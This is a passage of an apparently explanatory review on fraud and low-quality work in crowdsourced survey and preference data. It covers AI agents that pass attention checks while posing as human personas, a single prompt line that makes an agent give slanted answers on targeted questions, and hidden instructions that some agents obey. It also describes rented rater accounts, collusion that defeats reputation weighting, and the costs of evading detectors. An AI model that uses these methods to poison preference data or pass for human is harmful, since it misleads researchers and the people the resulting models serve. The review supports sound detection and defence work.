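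Prolific funded the study, built the detector, and sells access to one of the groups that did well. Two of the authors work for the company and another used to advise it. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But the trial used only five kinds of agent, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool.

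Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a check from outside the company in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on people surveyed in person and on a range of AI agents, then kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. Of the 211 people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 41% among respondents recruited from Mechanical Turk through a company called CloudResearch, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. These rates can include people as well as agents, because a person who pastes in answers can also fail.

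The results agree with those of the Prolific-funded study on the best and worst platforms, but Zhang and colleagues found more warning signs on the platforms in between. Mechanical Turk did worst in both studies, as it had in Xu and Malkin's experiment. Its poor results are becoming less relevant to new projects because the platform announced it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

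One agent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues escaped detection every time, though its designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. That loss would deter anyone who cheats for money, but not necessarily someone who wants to influence a model. At $6.23 per vote, the 401 votes that reversed a majority in the earlier example would cost about $2,500, plus the cost of the accounts. The total would be lower if each account voted on many pairs.

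Suspicious responses can also change a survey's average rating. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI, and those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for everyone else. Among Mechanical Turk participants, the average was 2.33 with the suspicious responses and 1.22 without them. People who use AI to answer surveys may sincerely think it acceptable, so the higher ratings may reflect their own views rather than AI output.

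### The dispute over prevalence

Westwood's demonstration started an argument about how far the problem had already spread. Early in 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that response-time patterns in one of their own Prolific datasets might have come from bots. Chetverikov showed that the patterns could not establish that bots were present. The group accepted his criticism in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but maintained its warning and released videos of agents completing three typical experiments.

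Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile replied to the group's original warning, arguing that contamination was already "real and substantial". Their evidence was an audit of one platform that looked for signs of AI use in typing speed and pasting. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) disputed the conclusion in a letter, *Reply to Westwood*. *PNAS*, which had published the other side's articles, rejected the letter in May, and they posted it online as submitted.

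Their main complaint was that Westwood's side treated three different things as one: a person asking a chatbot for help with some answers, a person handing an agent a link to complete one survey, and someone running agents that keep up their own accounts on a platform, build a plausible history and avoid checks for coordinated activity. The third is much harder, and passing one survey's tests does not show that an agent can do it. The distinction is sound, and it also limits what the audit can prove, since pasted text is mainly evidence of people getting help.

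Rothschild and colleagues also argued that the audit had not used known deterrents, such as asking workers to avoid AI, and so had probably found more AI use than a careful researcher would. This objection matters for estimating how much contaminated data ends up in a well-run study, but it is weaker against the audit as a measure of what workers do when nobody tries to stop them. Even the best combination of deterrents that Veselovsky and colleagues tested did not eliminate AI use.

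Both sides have withheld material that critics would need. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood kept his agent's code private, and that he and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. Prolific has also kept its detector private. Rothschild and Andrew Gordon, who signed the letter, also co-wrote the agent study, and they declared that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has cited the agent study in an open letter, where he calls the threat more hypothetical than empirical for now.

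The two sides could agree on the rate of chatbot use and still disagree about the harm. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) used keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants to look for chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues cite its estimate that chatbot help with 10% of answers would shrink an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. This is the expected loss if those answers carried no information, and at 1% the effect would be about 0.396. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which chatbot help at a rate of 4.4% inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. Such an error comes from answers that lean one way, so a larger sample would not remove it.

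### How 1% and 33–46% can both be right

The published rates measure different things:

| Rate | Share of what | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33–46% | Summaries | One task on Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Text classifier |
| 33–35% | Summaries | The same task on Prolific, 2023 | Text classifier |
| 8% | Participants | One survey on Prolific, 2025 | Browser logs |
| 1.00% | Submissions | All kinds of Prolific studies, 2022–2026 | Chat histories |
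| 68.4% | Workers, at least once | The same studies | Chat histories |
| 11–14% | Workers, at least once | Any Prolific study, asked in 2026 | Self-report |

The choice of task probably explains most of the gap between a third and 1%, since both rates were found on Prolific. If tasks like the summarising one made up 3% of workers' submissions, and workers used a chatbot for a third of those submissions and no others, the overall rate would be 1%. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, also reports use near a third in text-heavy crowd work and describes the risk as varying by setting.

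Estimates also depend on the platform and the method of detection. Sehgal and colleagues could use the chat histories to exclude answers in which ChatGPT had only corrected a worker's grammar, which they could not have done with a text classifier or a record of pasting. Counting every copy or paste gave a still higher figure in a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), where 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use than an estimate of it.

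The 1% figure may be too low. About three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories. Any conversations that workers had deleted would probably be missing too. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study donated their chats, and those with the most to hide may have been the least willing. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who later refused to share their work records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, although this comparison leaves out everyone who had refused at the start. But studying only weekly users probably raised the rate. If less frequent users never sought help, the rate across all workers would be closer to 0.6%.

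Given these biases, the true rate could plausibly be two or three times the recorded rate, but unrecorded help would have to be more than thirty times as common as recorded help to bring the rate for ordinary Prolific work up to a third. The records support less confidence about raters elsewhere, because they come from one of the best-regarded research platforms and do not cover the vendors that supply most large preference datasets. Those vendors' workers may do one kind of task for weeks.

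## Investigations of traded accounts and the limits of reputation

The vendors that supply most large preference datasets do not publish their work records, so outsiders learn about fraud by raters mainly from reporters, leaked documents and the raters themselves. Much of this evidence concerns Scale AI, an American company that sells training data to AI developers. Scale AI's platform Outlier pays freelancers to write prompts and to compare or correct chatbots' answers. The company has also run an older labelling platform called Remotasks. Reporters have found people doing such work under other people's names. This is a problem for reputation weighting, which weights a rater's judgements by their record, because the record stays with the account when someone else takes it over.

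### The market in verified accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, starts from a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week for remote work. The post included a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard and a link to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. The group's organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, claimed to have verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Other posts offered accounts on similar platforms, including Prolific.

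To open such an account, a worker gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, supplies an identity document and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Sellers describe an account that has passed these checks as "ready to task".

The reporters joined the group as "Bartolome", using a Spanish phone number. A man calling himself Felix, with a Kenyan number, asked for Bartolome's personal details so that he could open an account in that name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. Residential proxies are harder for platforms to detect than most commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), whose addresses are well known. Outlier's system texted Bartolome's phone and then asked for his photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they did not learn whether the account would have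 passed the remaining checks. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way.

Bartolome tried to buy an account from a seller called Rehan, who asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, with a proxy included. After receiving the money, Rehan asked for another $30 and then another $50, and the reporters gave up without getting an account. Some of the advertised accounts may therefore not exist, and a count of advertisements would be a poor measure of the trade.

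The evidence that accounts are rented is stronger. The reporters posed as "Tudor", from Romania, and advertised for people to work on his account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One of them, Victor, showed a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and told Tudor that its owner paid him half. Another, Jonathan, sent images from an Italian account with dates, project names and the address of the proxy he used. An identity check at sign-up does little to prevent this, because the owner is a real person with genuine documents who lets someone else do the work.

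The main attraction of a traded account is the difference in pay between countries. Outlier advertises up to $12.50 an hour for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which reports on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Someone who kept 40% of the earnings from a $35-an-hour account would make $14. The comparison is rough because the offers are for different work and from different dates, but it shows why a worker might accept less than half of someone else's wage.

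Other workers have no legal way to join a platform. In March 2024 Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, where many people knew how to do the work. Scale attributed the closures to stronger security protocols and said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted that its notices never reached the Kenyan workers.

These shadow workers may still give good judgements. Victor said that accounts were suspended mainly for poor work, so someone who rents an account has a reason to do the job properly. The harm depends on what the developer needs from the worker. A mathematician in Nairobi can check a proof as well from an Italian account as from their own, but a developer who wants to know which answers Italians prefer would be recording the wrong person's preferences.

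Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor passes identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Its monitoring does catch some accounts used by someone other than the person who signed up. Mugo, who claimed to manage a team in Kenya and was looking for more accounts, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his and that he could not work out why.

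### Spam in a project for Google

In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* published an investigation of Scale's work for Google, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the documents covered a programme called Bulba Experts between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but contributors flooded it with work labelled as spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

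A former queue manager, who reviewed submissions, said that nobody verified the degrees clients required. The manager also said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group. Some contributors whom Scale caught returned using a VPN. Supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

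Scale's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before delivery to customers (*Inc.*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). The former contractors complained mainly that spammers got paid. Both accounts could be true if Scale paid for bad answers and then discarded them. Measuring how much spam reached Google would require the delivered data, which neither side published.

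The documents' definition of spam is also easier to apply to written work than to comparisons. A reviewer can easily recognise a paragraph of gibberish, but a random choice between two answers looks like any other choice. A project with the same workforce and only comparison tasks might have had fewer reports of spam even if its data were no better.

### People behind apparent bots

Research on Amazon Mechanical Turk provides more systematic evidence that people work under false locations. Leib Litman and his colleagues studied accounts with a history of poor answers, many of which other researchers had blamed on bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they showed respondents pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Of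 the problematic respondents, 96% gave the Indian names.

Their other answers followed human patterns too. They said yes more often than no, as people do when they hope to qualify for more surveys, and they gave lower estimates of Mount Everest's height after seeing a low number. The team then invited respondents whose answers looked automated to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The team also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

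The posts make bought IDs a plausible explanation for how people in India entered surveys meant for Americans, but the team did not trace each respondent's account to a sale. Litman also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he cofounded CloudResearch, which sells access to vetted survey participants. Still, a study of one of its products, *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, cites several earlier papers to support the view that people abroad who enter US-only studies are among the platform's largest sources of poor data.

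A rater who cannot read both answers well is worse for preference data than one who is merely in the wrong country. A rater who reads poorly might click at random or, more harmfully, choose by something visible at a glance, such as length or formatting, which could bias many raters' answers in the same way.

Reporters who enter a market and researchers who interview suspects can establish that a practice exists and how it works. They cannot estimate what share of the data it affects, because nobody drew a random sample of accounts and checked who was using them. Sellers' claims about their output do not help much. If Felix produced ten accounts a day, as he claimed, he would produce 3,650 a year, equal to about 0.4% of the number of freelancers on Outlier in late 2026, which was more than 900,000. But nobody knows how many other sellers there are, how long their accounts last or how much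 work is done through each one.

### Pay, surveillance and weak evidence

Bird and Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed over 50 of them in depth for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One, a British student, earned $15 an hour from Outlier for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Workers also described timers that cut their rate, or sometimes cancelled payment, when a task ran over. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports a similar case on another contract, where the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and workers who exceeded it lost their pay.

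Rules like these reward shortcuts, and so do bonuses for volume. Outlier has offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews by a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours without a break would have less than five minutes per task.

Penalties can be severe, even when there is little evidence. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without warning and for any reason. According to Cook in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, the terms also allow Outlier to keep some or all of a worker's accrued pay if it finds a violation. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch about spending around three days comparing pairs of answers from two AI models and earning $20 to $30. The worker said Outlier then suspended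 the account for breaching its policy, gave no proper explanation and paid nothing. These claims come from one person, and Outlier did not respond to AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

Wrongful bans are hard to avoid when cheating is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' study of AI agents, 2.4% of the people surveyed in person failed at least one test meant to catch AI. Suppose a platform applied such tests to 10,000 workers, of whom 100 were cheating, and caught every cheat. At the same 2.4% rate, it would also flag about 238 honest workers. If it banned everyone it flagged, 70% of those banned would be innocent. Excluding a whole country is cruder, because it punishes people for what others there did and gives honest workers a reason to buy an account.

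Stricter identity checks can raise privacy objections. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale in four European countries. They allege that Outlier repeatedly demanded identity documents and videos of workers' faces without explanation, and that up to 19 trackers recorded activity such as keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale called the claims unfounded. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, that workers consented, and that they turn on the screen-recording tool themselves. The dispute complicates the design of defences, because a repeated face check is one of the few measures that could reveal that an account's owner has rented it out.

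### Estimating who is reliable

Instead of investigating who is behind an account, a requester can look at the quality of its judgements. This seems to need an answer key, but Dawid and Skene showed how to manage without one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). If several raters judge the same tasks, a requester can estimate the right answers and the raters' error rates together:

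1. Take the majority's choice on each task as a first estimate of the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by counting how often the rater differs from those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

When there are two equally common answers and each rater has a single error rate e, the appropriate weight for a rater's vote is

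$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

A rater who errs 10% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who errs 30% of the time has a weight of 0.85. A random clicker errs half the time and has a weight of zero. The full method follows the same principle but estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 45 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 13, and Ben and Carla are outvoted on 21 each. If the majority is treated as correct, Ana is right 87% of the time and the others 79%. Ana's vote then has a weight of 1.90, while Ben's and Carla's have 1.32 each, or 2.65 together before rounding. When Ben and Carla both disagree with Ana, they still outvote her, but narrowly, and the weights imply a 32% chance that she is right.

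The next round takes this uncertainty into account. On each of the 13 pairs, Ana gets credit for 0.32 of a right answer, and Ben and Carla get 0.68 each instead of 1. Their estimated accuracy falls, which makes it more likely that Ana was right, which lowers their accuracy further:

| Stage | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Carla's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
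| After one repeat | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After six repeats | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| At the end | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By the sixth repeat, Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined, and the method reverses the majority on all 13 pairs. The counts in this example match those expected from three people who make independent mistakes and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, so the final estimates are correct. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with about 87% for a simple majority.

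The method succeeds here because it correctly assumes that each pair has one right answer and that the raters have no common reason to make the same mistakes.

### Versions for preference data

Chatbot users ask their own questions and rarely judge the same pair of answers, so the original method cannot compare them directly. Cai and Li solve this by using their pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They start with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, estimate each user's attentiveness from how often that user picked the stronger model's answer, revise the guess, and repeat. Once the estimates settle, the developer discards the judgements of the least attentive users.

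Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. An existing reward model stood in for human judgement. Each user followed the reward model's preference when attentive and otherwise chose at random. They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, once on all the data and once on the data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often each resulting model beat the starting model. Across two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%.

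The effect of filtering depended on the gap between the two models. In one case, an attentive user would prefer the stronger model 98% of the time, while a random clicker should pick it about half the time. Filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64% in that case. When the two models were equally good, attentive and careless users both chose each model about half the time, and filtering made no difference. A filter that knew each simulated user's true attentiveness reached 67% in both cases.

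These tests favour the method because the simulated users matched its assumptions exactly. None of them tried to steer the model. In the 98% case, a user who judged 48 pairs honestly and deliberately chose the worse answer on the other two would still pick the stronger model about 47 times out of 50, and so look more attentive than the average user in the test. Cai and Li also assume that all users would prefer the stronger model equally often if they paid attention. Someone who mostly asks easy questions, which both models answer well, could therefore look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kinds of questions they ask.

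*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) takes another approach, in which several users compare the same examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The method estimates each user's reliability from how users agree with one another, then trains the agent on their judgements weighted by reliability. In most of the preliminary tests, agents trained this way outperformed those trained on a majority vote or on any single user's judgements. The advantage was largest when users' error rates differed widely, which makes sense because a majority vote already works well when users are about equally reliable. The results also suggested that the method could detect a minority with a different view, which would let a developer investigate a disagreement before treating it as error.

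### Bought reputations and shared mistakes

A good reputation passes to whoever buys the account. Suppose 95% of an account's 1,000 recorded judgements were right, but its new user is right only 60% of the time. After another 100 judgements, the account's overall accuracy is still about 92%. That gives it a weight of 2.42, about six times the 0.41 that the new user deserves. Counting only recent judgements would reveal the change sooner, but would make honest raters' weights less accurate because each weight would depend on fewer judgements.

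A bad reputation is even easier to escape, since its owner can abandon the account. The requester must therefore decide how much weight to give newcomers. If a new account counts as much as an average one, a banned cheat loses only the price of a replacement. Starting newcomers at zero makes bans more effective, but it shuts out honest beginners until they have done enough unpaid or uncounted work to build a record, and it makes old accounts more valuable to buyers. Sehgal and colleagues found that a few workers were behind most of the chatbot use on Prolific, but banning them would work only if they did not return under new accounts.

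Collusion defeats the calculation. Suppose Ben and Carla now copy their choices from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while Ana still works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Carla always agree, so they form the majority on every pair and outvote Ana on about 34 pairs in 100. The method therefore gives them an estimated error rate of zero and Ana one of 34%, and repeating the steps does not change these estimates. The final answers are right only 70% of the time, and a requester who removed the rater with the highest estimated error rate would remove Ana, the most accurate of the three.

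Colluders can control the majority vote on some pairs without being a majority of the workforce. If one group controls a fifth of the accounts and the requester assigns three accounts at random to each pair, the group will have at least two of the three votes on about 10% of pairs. Comparing raters across many pairs can reveal the group if most other raters judge independently, but as more of those raters consult the same chatbot, it becomes harder to tell which side is right.

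Honest minorities can lose their influence in much the same way. Suppose half of the pairs differ only in length, and 70% of raters always prefer the longer answer while 30% always prefer the shorter one. The other half differ in factual accuracy, which every rater judges correctly 90% of the time. With many raters per pair, the method treats the longer answer as correct in the first half. Raters who prefer short answers then appear to be right on only 45% of all pairs, which gives them a weight slightly below zero, compared with 2.94 for everyone else. They lose their influence on factual accuracy as well, although they judge it just as accurately as the other raters.

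A requester could avoid this error by calculating separate reputations for matters of fact and matters of taste. Gold questions about facts would then show that Ana is more reliable than two people who copy the same chatbot. Matters of taste have no such test, so a low reputation there may only mean that a rater disagrees with most of the others.

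## Tests of attention checks and gold questions

A rater's reputation is only as reliable as the questions used to measure it. Survey researchers use attention checks, which attentive people answer correctly but careless people often fail. Annotation buyers hide gold questions, whose answers they already know, among ordinary tasks. AI agents now pass most traditional attention checks. Gold questions suit preference data better, but raters can adjust their effort in response to them, and people with unusual tastes can fail them even when they answer honestly.

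### What each check assumes

An instructed-response check tells the respondent which option to choose, such as "strongly agree". Requesters assume that anyone who chooses another option has not read the question. A random clicker passes one check in five on a five-point scale, but one in two when there are only two answers to choose from. In the two-answer case, a requester would need five checks to cut the clicker's chance of passing them all to about 3%.

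Logic puzzles and comprehension questions require reasoning as well as reading, on the assumption that careless people and simple scripts will fail them. Some honest people also fail because they find the puzzle hard or know the language poorly. A minimum response time flags anyone who answers faster than a person could read, but it cannot distinguish a slow reader from someone who left the page open. Other questions ask about nearly impossible experiences, such as a trip to the moon, because people who click at random will sometimes say yes.

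Reverse shibboleths ask for something that a language model can do easily but most people can't, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing a program in Fortran, an old programming language. A correct answer suggests that the respondent used a model, so the check works only if the model answers as well as it can.

### An agent that passes

In 2025 Westwood built an agent in which a program reads survey pages and enters answers, and a language model decides what to answer. For each run he drew a random persona, including an age, education, income and home state. The agent kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. He gave it one general prompt of about 500 words, with no guidance on particular questions.

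Westwood tested the agent on 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, all on two of the checks. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and it declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths. Its imitation was imperfect, however. It gave the correct capital for about 75% of US states, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

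People pass attention checks less reliably than agents. Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks* that highly rated Prolific participants passed them 86% of the time. A filter that removed 14% of people and 0.2% of agents would raise the agents' share of a sample from 1% to about 1.2%.

Westwood then added a sentence telling the agent to favour one political party. The agent chose the Republican candidate for 2028 in 38% of runs without this sentence, 97% with a pro-Republican version and 1% with a pro-Democratic version, while the party affiliations it reported barely changed. An attention check cannot catch this, because the agent follows every instruction in the survey and gives false answers only on the targeted question. Someone poisoning preference data could likewise follow every instruction and give false answers only on the comparisons they want to influence.

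Westwood used seven published national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign to estimate how few such answers could mislead a pollster. This was a calculation, and no fake answers were inserted into the polls, which had an average sample of 1,599. Adding between 10 and 52 answers, all for the same candidate, would have changed who was ahead. Adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a sample of 1,599 is about 16 people, so 17 extra answers would reverse it.

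### Passing one survey and surviving in a panel

Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts on a survey panel and would have to be selected for the poll. He expects the risk to be greatest in panels that anyone can join, and almost zero in polls that recruit from randomly chosen telephone numbers or home addresses.

Rothschild and colleagues' reply centres on this gap. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a persistent identity for each respondent and a record of their behaviour across studies. They also verify devices and look for unusual patterns across all their respondents.

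Some evidence suggests that such measures work. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found few signs of agents outside Mechanical Turk. Zhang and colleagues examined enrolment on the platforms with low failure rates and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. But Rothschild and colleagues do not measure how many agents a panel stops, and they call for experiments on whether agents can maintain accounts under a platform's scrutiny.

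This protection only partly carries over to preference data. It works best where raters have long histories and the platform controls who uses each account. Rented accounts weaken it, and a visitor to an open voting site may have no history. An attacker may also need fewer accounts than in a poll, because one rater can supply many judgements.

### Cheaper agents

Cost is another deterrent, since the one agent that escaped all of Zhang and colleagues' tests cost about six times what the survey paid. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether much cheaper agents could also evade detection. They paired language models with frameworks, the software that presents a web page to the model and carries out its clicks. They ran nine combinations 40 times each through a survey that 3,242 people on Prolific had also taken.

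Three of the combinations used only freely downloadable parts and ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the only running cost was electricity. The other six cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. These figures exclude hardware and setup time.

Each of the nine combinations failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Tests of how a respondent operates the page, such as logging attempts to paste, exposed all four fully commercial agents. The free agents seldom failed those tests, but they always obeyed one of the hidden instructions in the page's code, which the commercial agents ignored.

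None of the agents in these two studies was both cheap and undetected. However, Rilla and colleagues, unlike the designer of the expensive agent, did not tune their agents to pass the checks. Their results therefore weaken the argument from cost but do not show that a cheap agent can evade a determined search.

Rilla and colleagues recommend analysing written answers, which separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did by their measure. But the comparison is uneven, because the measure adds up differences over the 1,024 numbers that represent a text and uses a single number for, say, completion time. Text would therefore score higher even if every number differed by the same amount. The free agents' median score of 21 for text is about two-thirds of a standard deviation per number. The measure also compares group averages, which can differ clearly even when many individuals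 overlap.

Catching individual agents from their writing is harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors of machine-written text fail on agents with a detailed persona. A method based on how much a respondent's answers vary scored 0.14 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it needs several written answers from each person, and comparison tasks usually collect none. A requester could ask raters to explain their choices, but each judgement would then take longer.

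### Newer checks

Prolific's trial of its own detector, which outsiders cannot inspect, also covered six other methods. Gordon gives these results:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
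| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Prolific's own detector | 100% | 0% |

The agents did worse on attention checks than Westwood's had, mainly because of one agent that Prolific had built itself.

Google's reCAPTCHA service scores how likely a visitor is to be human. How many agents it catches depends heavily on the cut-off, and a stricter cut-off also flags more people. Prolific used a cut-off of 0.9, and the agents in its test averaged 0.69. Rilla and colleagues flagged only scores of 0.5 or less, which helps explain why so many of their agents passed.

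More than 16% of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed in person failed some of the checks the researchers rejected. The five checks they kept were typing patterns, a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA. Typing patterns alone flagged none of the 211 people but every commercial agent given a short general prompt. They flagged only 63% of surveys in which a person helped one of those agents, and they do not work when raters only click.

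Attention checks that rely on pictures can also fail if the page's code contains written descriptions of the pictures. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents with small open models through a test survey 600 times. The agents passed the attention checks in every run they completed, including one that asked them to choose between two pictures. The models could not process images, so the agents relied on the descriptions. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, accuracy fell towards the 50% expected by chance. A model that could process images still did well on the picture check, though it often failed to finish the survey. Blind people's screen readers also depend on these descriptions.

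Video checks may be harder for machines to pass. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hid a number in a field of random black and white dots. The number and the background have the same texture but move differently, so a person can see the number in the video but not in any single frame. Of 182 people surveyed on Prolific, 181 solved it, in 10.7 seconds on average. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every attempt, even after the researchers explained how the video worked.

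This evidence is preliminary because Bleeker and Gotsch tested only two models, both from 2025, on a single number. They acknowledge that a specialised program might solve the task, and they advise a warning for people with photosensitive epilepsy. Solving the video also proves only that a person is present at that moment, so someone who reads the number and then asks a chatbot which answer is better will pass.

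Keeping checks secret may matter as much as their design. Six agents that experts built without seeing Zhang and colleagues' tests failed them every time, but the agent whose designer knew the tests did not. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on that study, points out that operators can learn from every published set of checks which behaviour to suppress. Scientists have to publish their methods, but a company collecting preference data can keep its checks private and change them often.

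Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect a shift towards physical evidence, such as eye tracking, which is harder to fake. They warn that such surveillance would drive away people who have reason to avoid being on a registry, including undocumented workers and political minorities. Preference data would then lack those people's judgements.

### Gold questions and strategic effort

Gold questions test a rater on the work itself. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses them with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer cannot observe how hard a worker tries. The rater chooses a level of effort, and the requester estimates it from the rater's answers to n gold questions. The requester pays the rater a base amount, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

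If raters never changed their effort, the chance that a diligent rater fails through bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions. But raters who respond to incentives will notice that a longer test makes passing almost certain at their current effort, so they can ease off towards the threshold with little risk. To prevent this, the requester has to set the threshold close to the effort it wants, and a diligent rater will then still fail occasionally.

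Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best pass-or-fail contract, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

and that in some cases no such contract can do better. A rough derivation shows where the rate comes from. Let z be the gap between the rater's effort and the threshold, measured in standard errors of the estimate. The standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so a little more effort raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to √n × φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The rater will stay at the desired effort only if this gain, multiplied by the value of the bonus, equals the cost of the extra effort. That cost does not depend on n, so φ(z) must shrink as 1/√n, which means that z grows only as √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, and it therefore shrinks as 1/√(n log n).

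Suppose a diligent rater fails a test of ten gold questions 10% of the time. If the strategic rate held exactly, a hundred questions would cut the chance of failure to about 2.2%. An exponential rate from the same starting point would cut it to one in ten billion.

Most people dislike risk, so the requester has to pay raters more when they can fail through bad luck. The gap between the requester's result and the ideal, in which it could observe effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. In the model, a single gold question would be enough if raters did not mind risk.

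The model describes raters who weigh pay against effort, but a bonus for careful work does not deter someone who wants to change the AI's behaviour.

### Choosing gold questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, because a wrong choice on a pair that splits raters evenly is not evidence of carelessness. The question should also have the same format as ordinary tasks and come from the same range of material, so that raters treat both alike. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since too few would leave the scheme open to attack.

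To find suitable pairs, they select those on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts then review them. They tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, when they took the 10% of pairs on which the reward model was most confident, it matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time.

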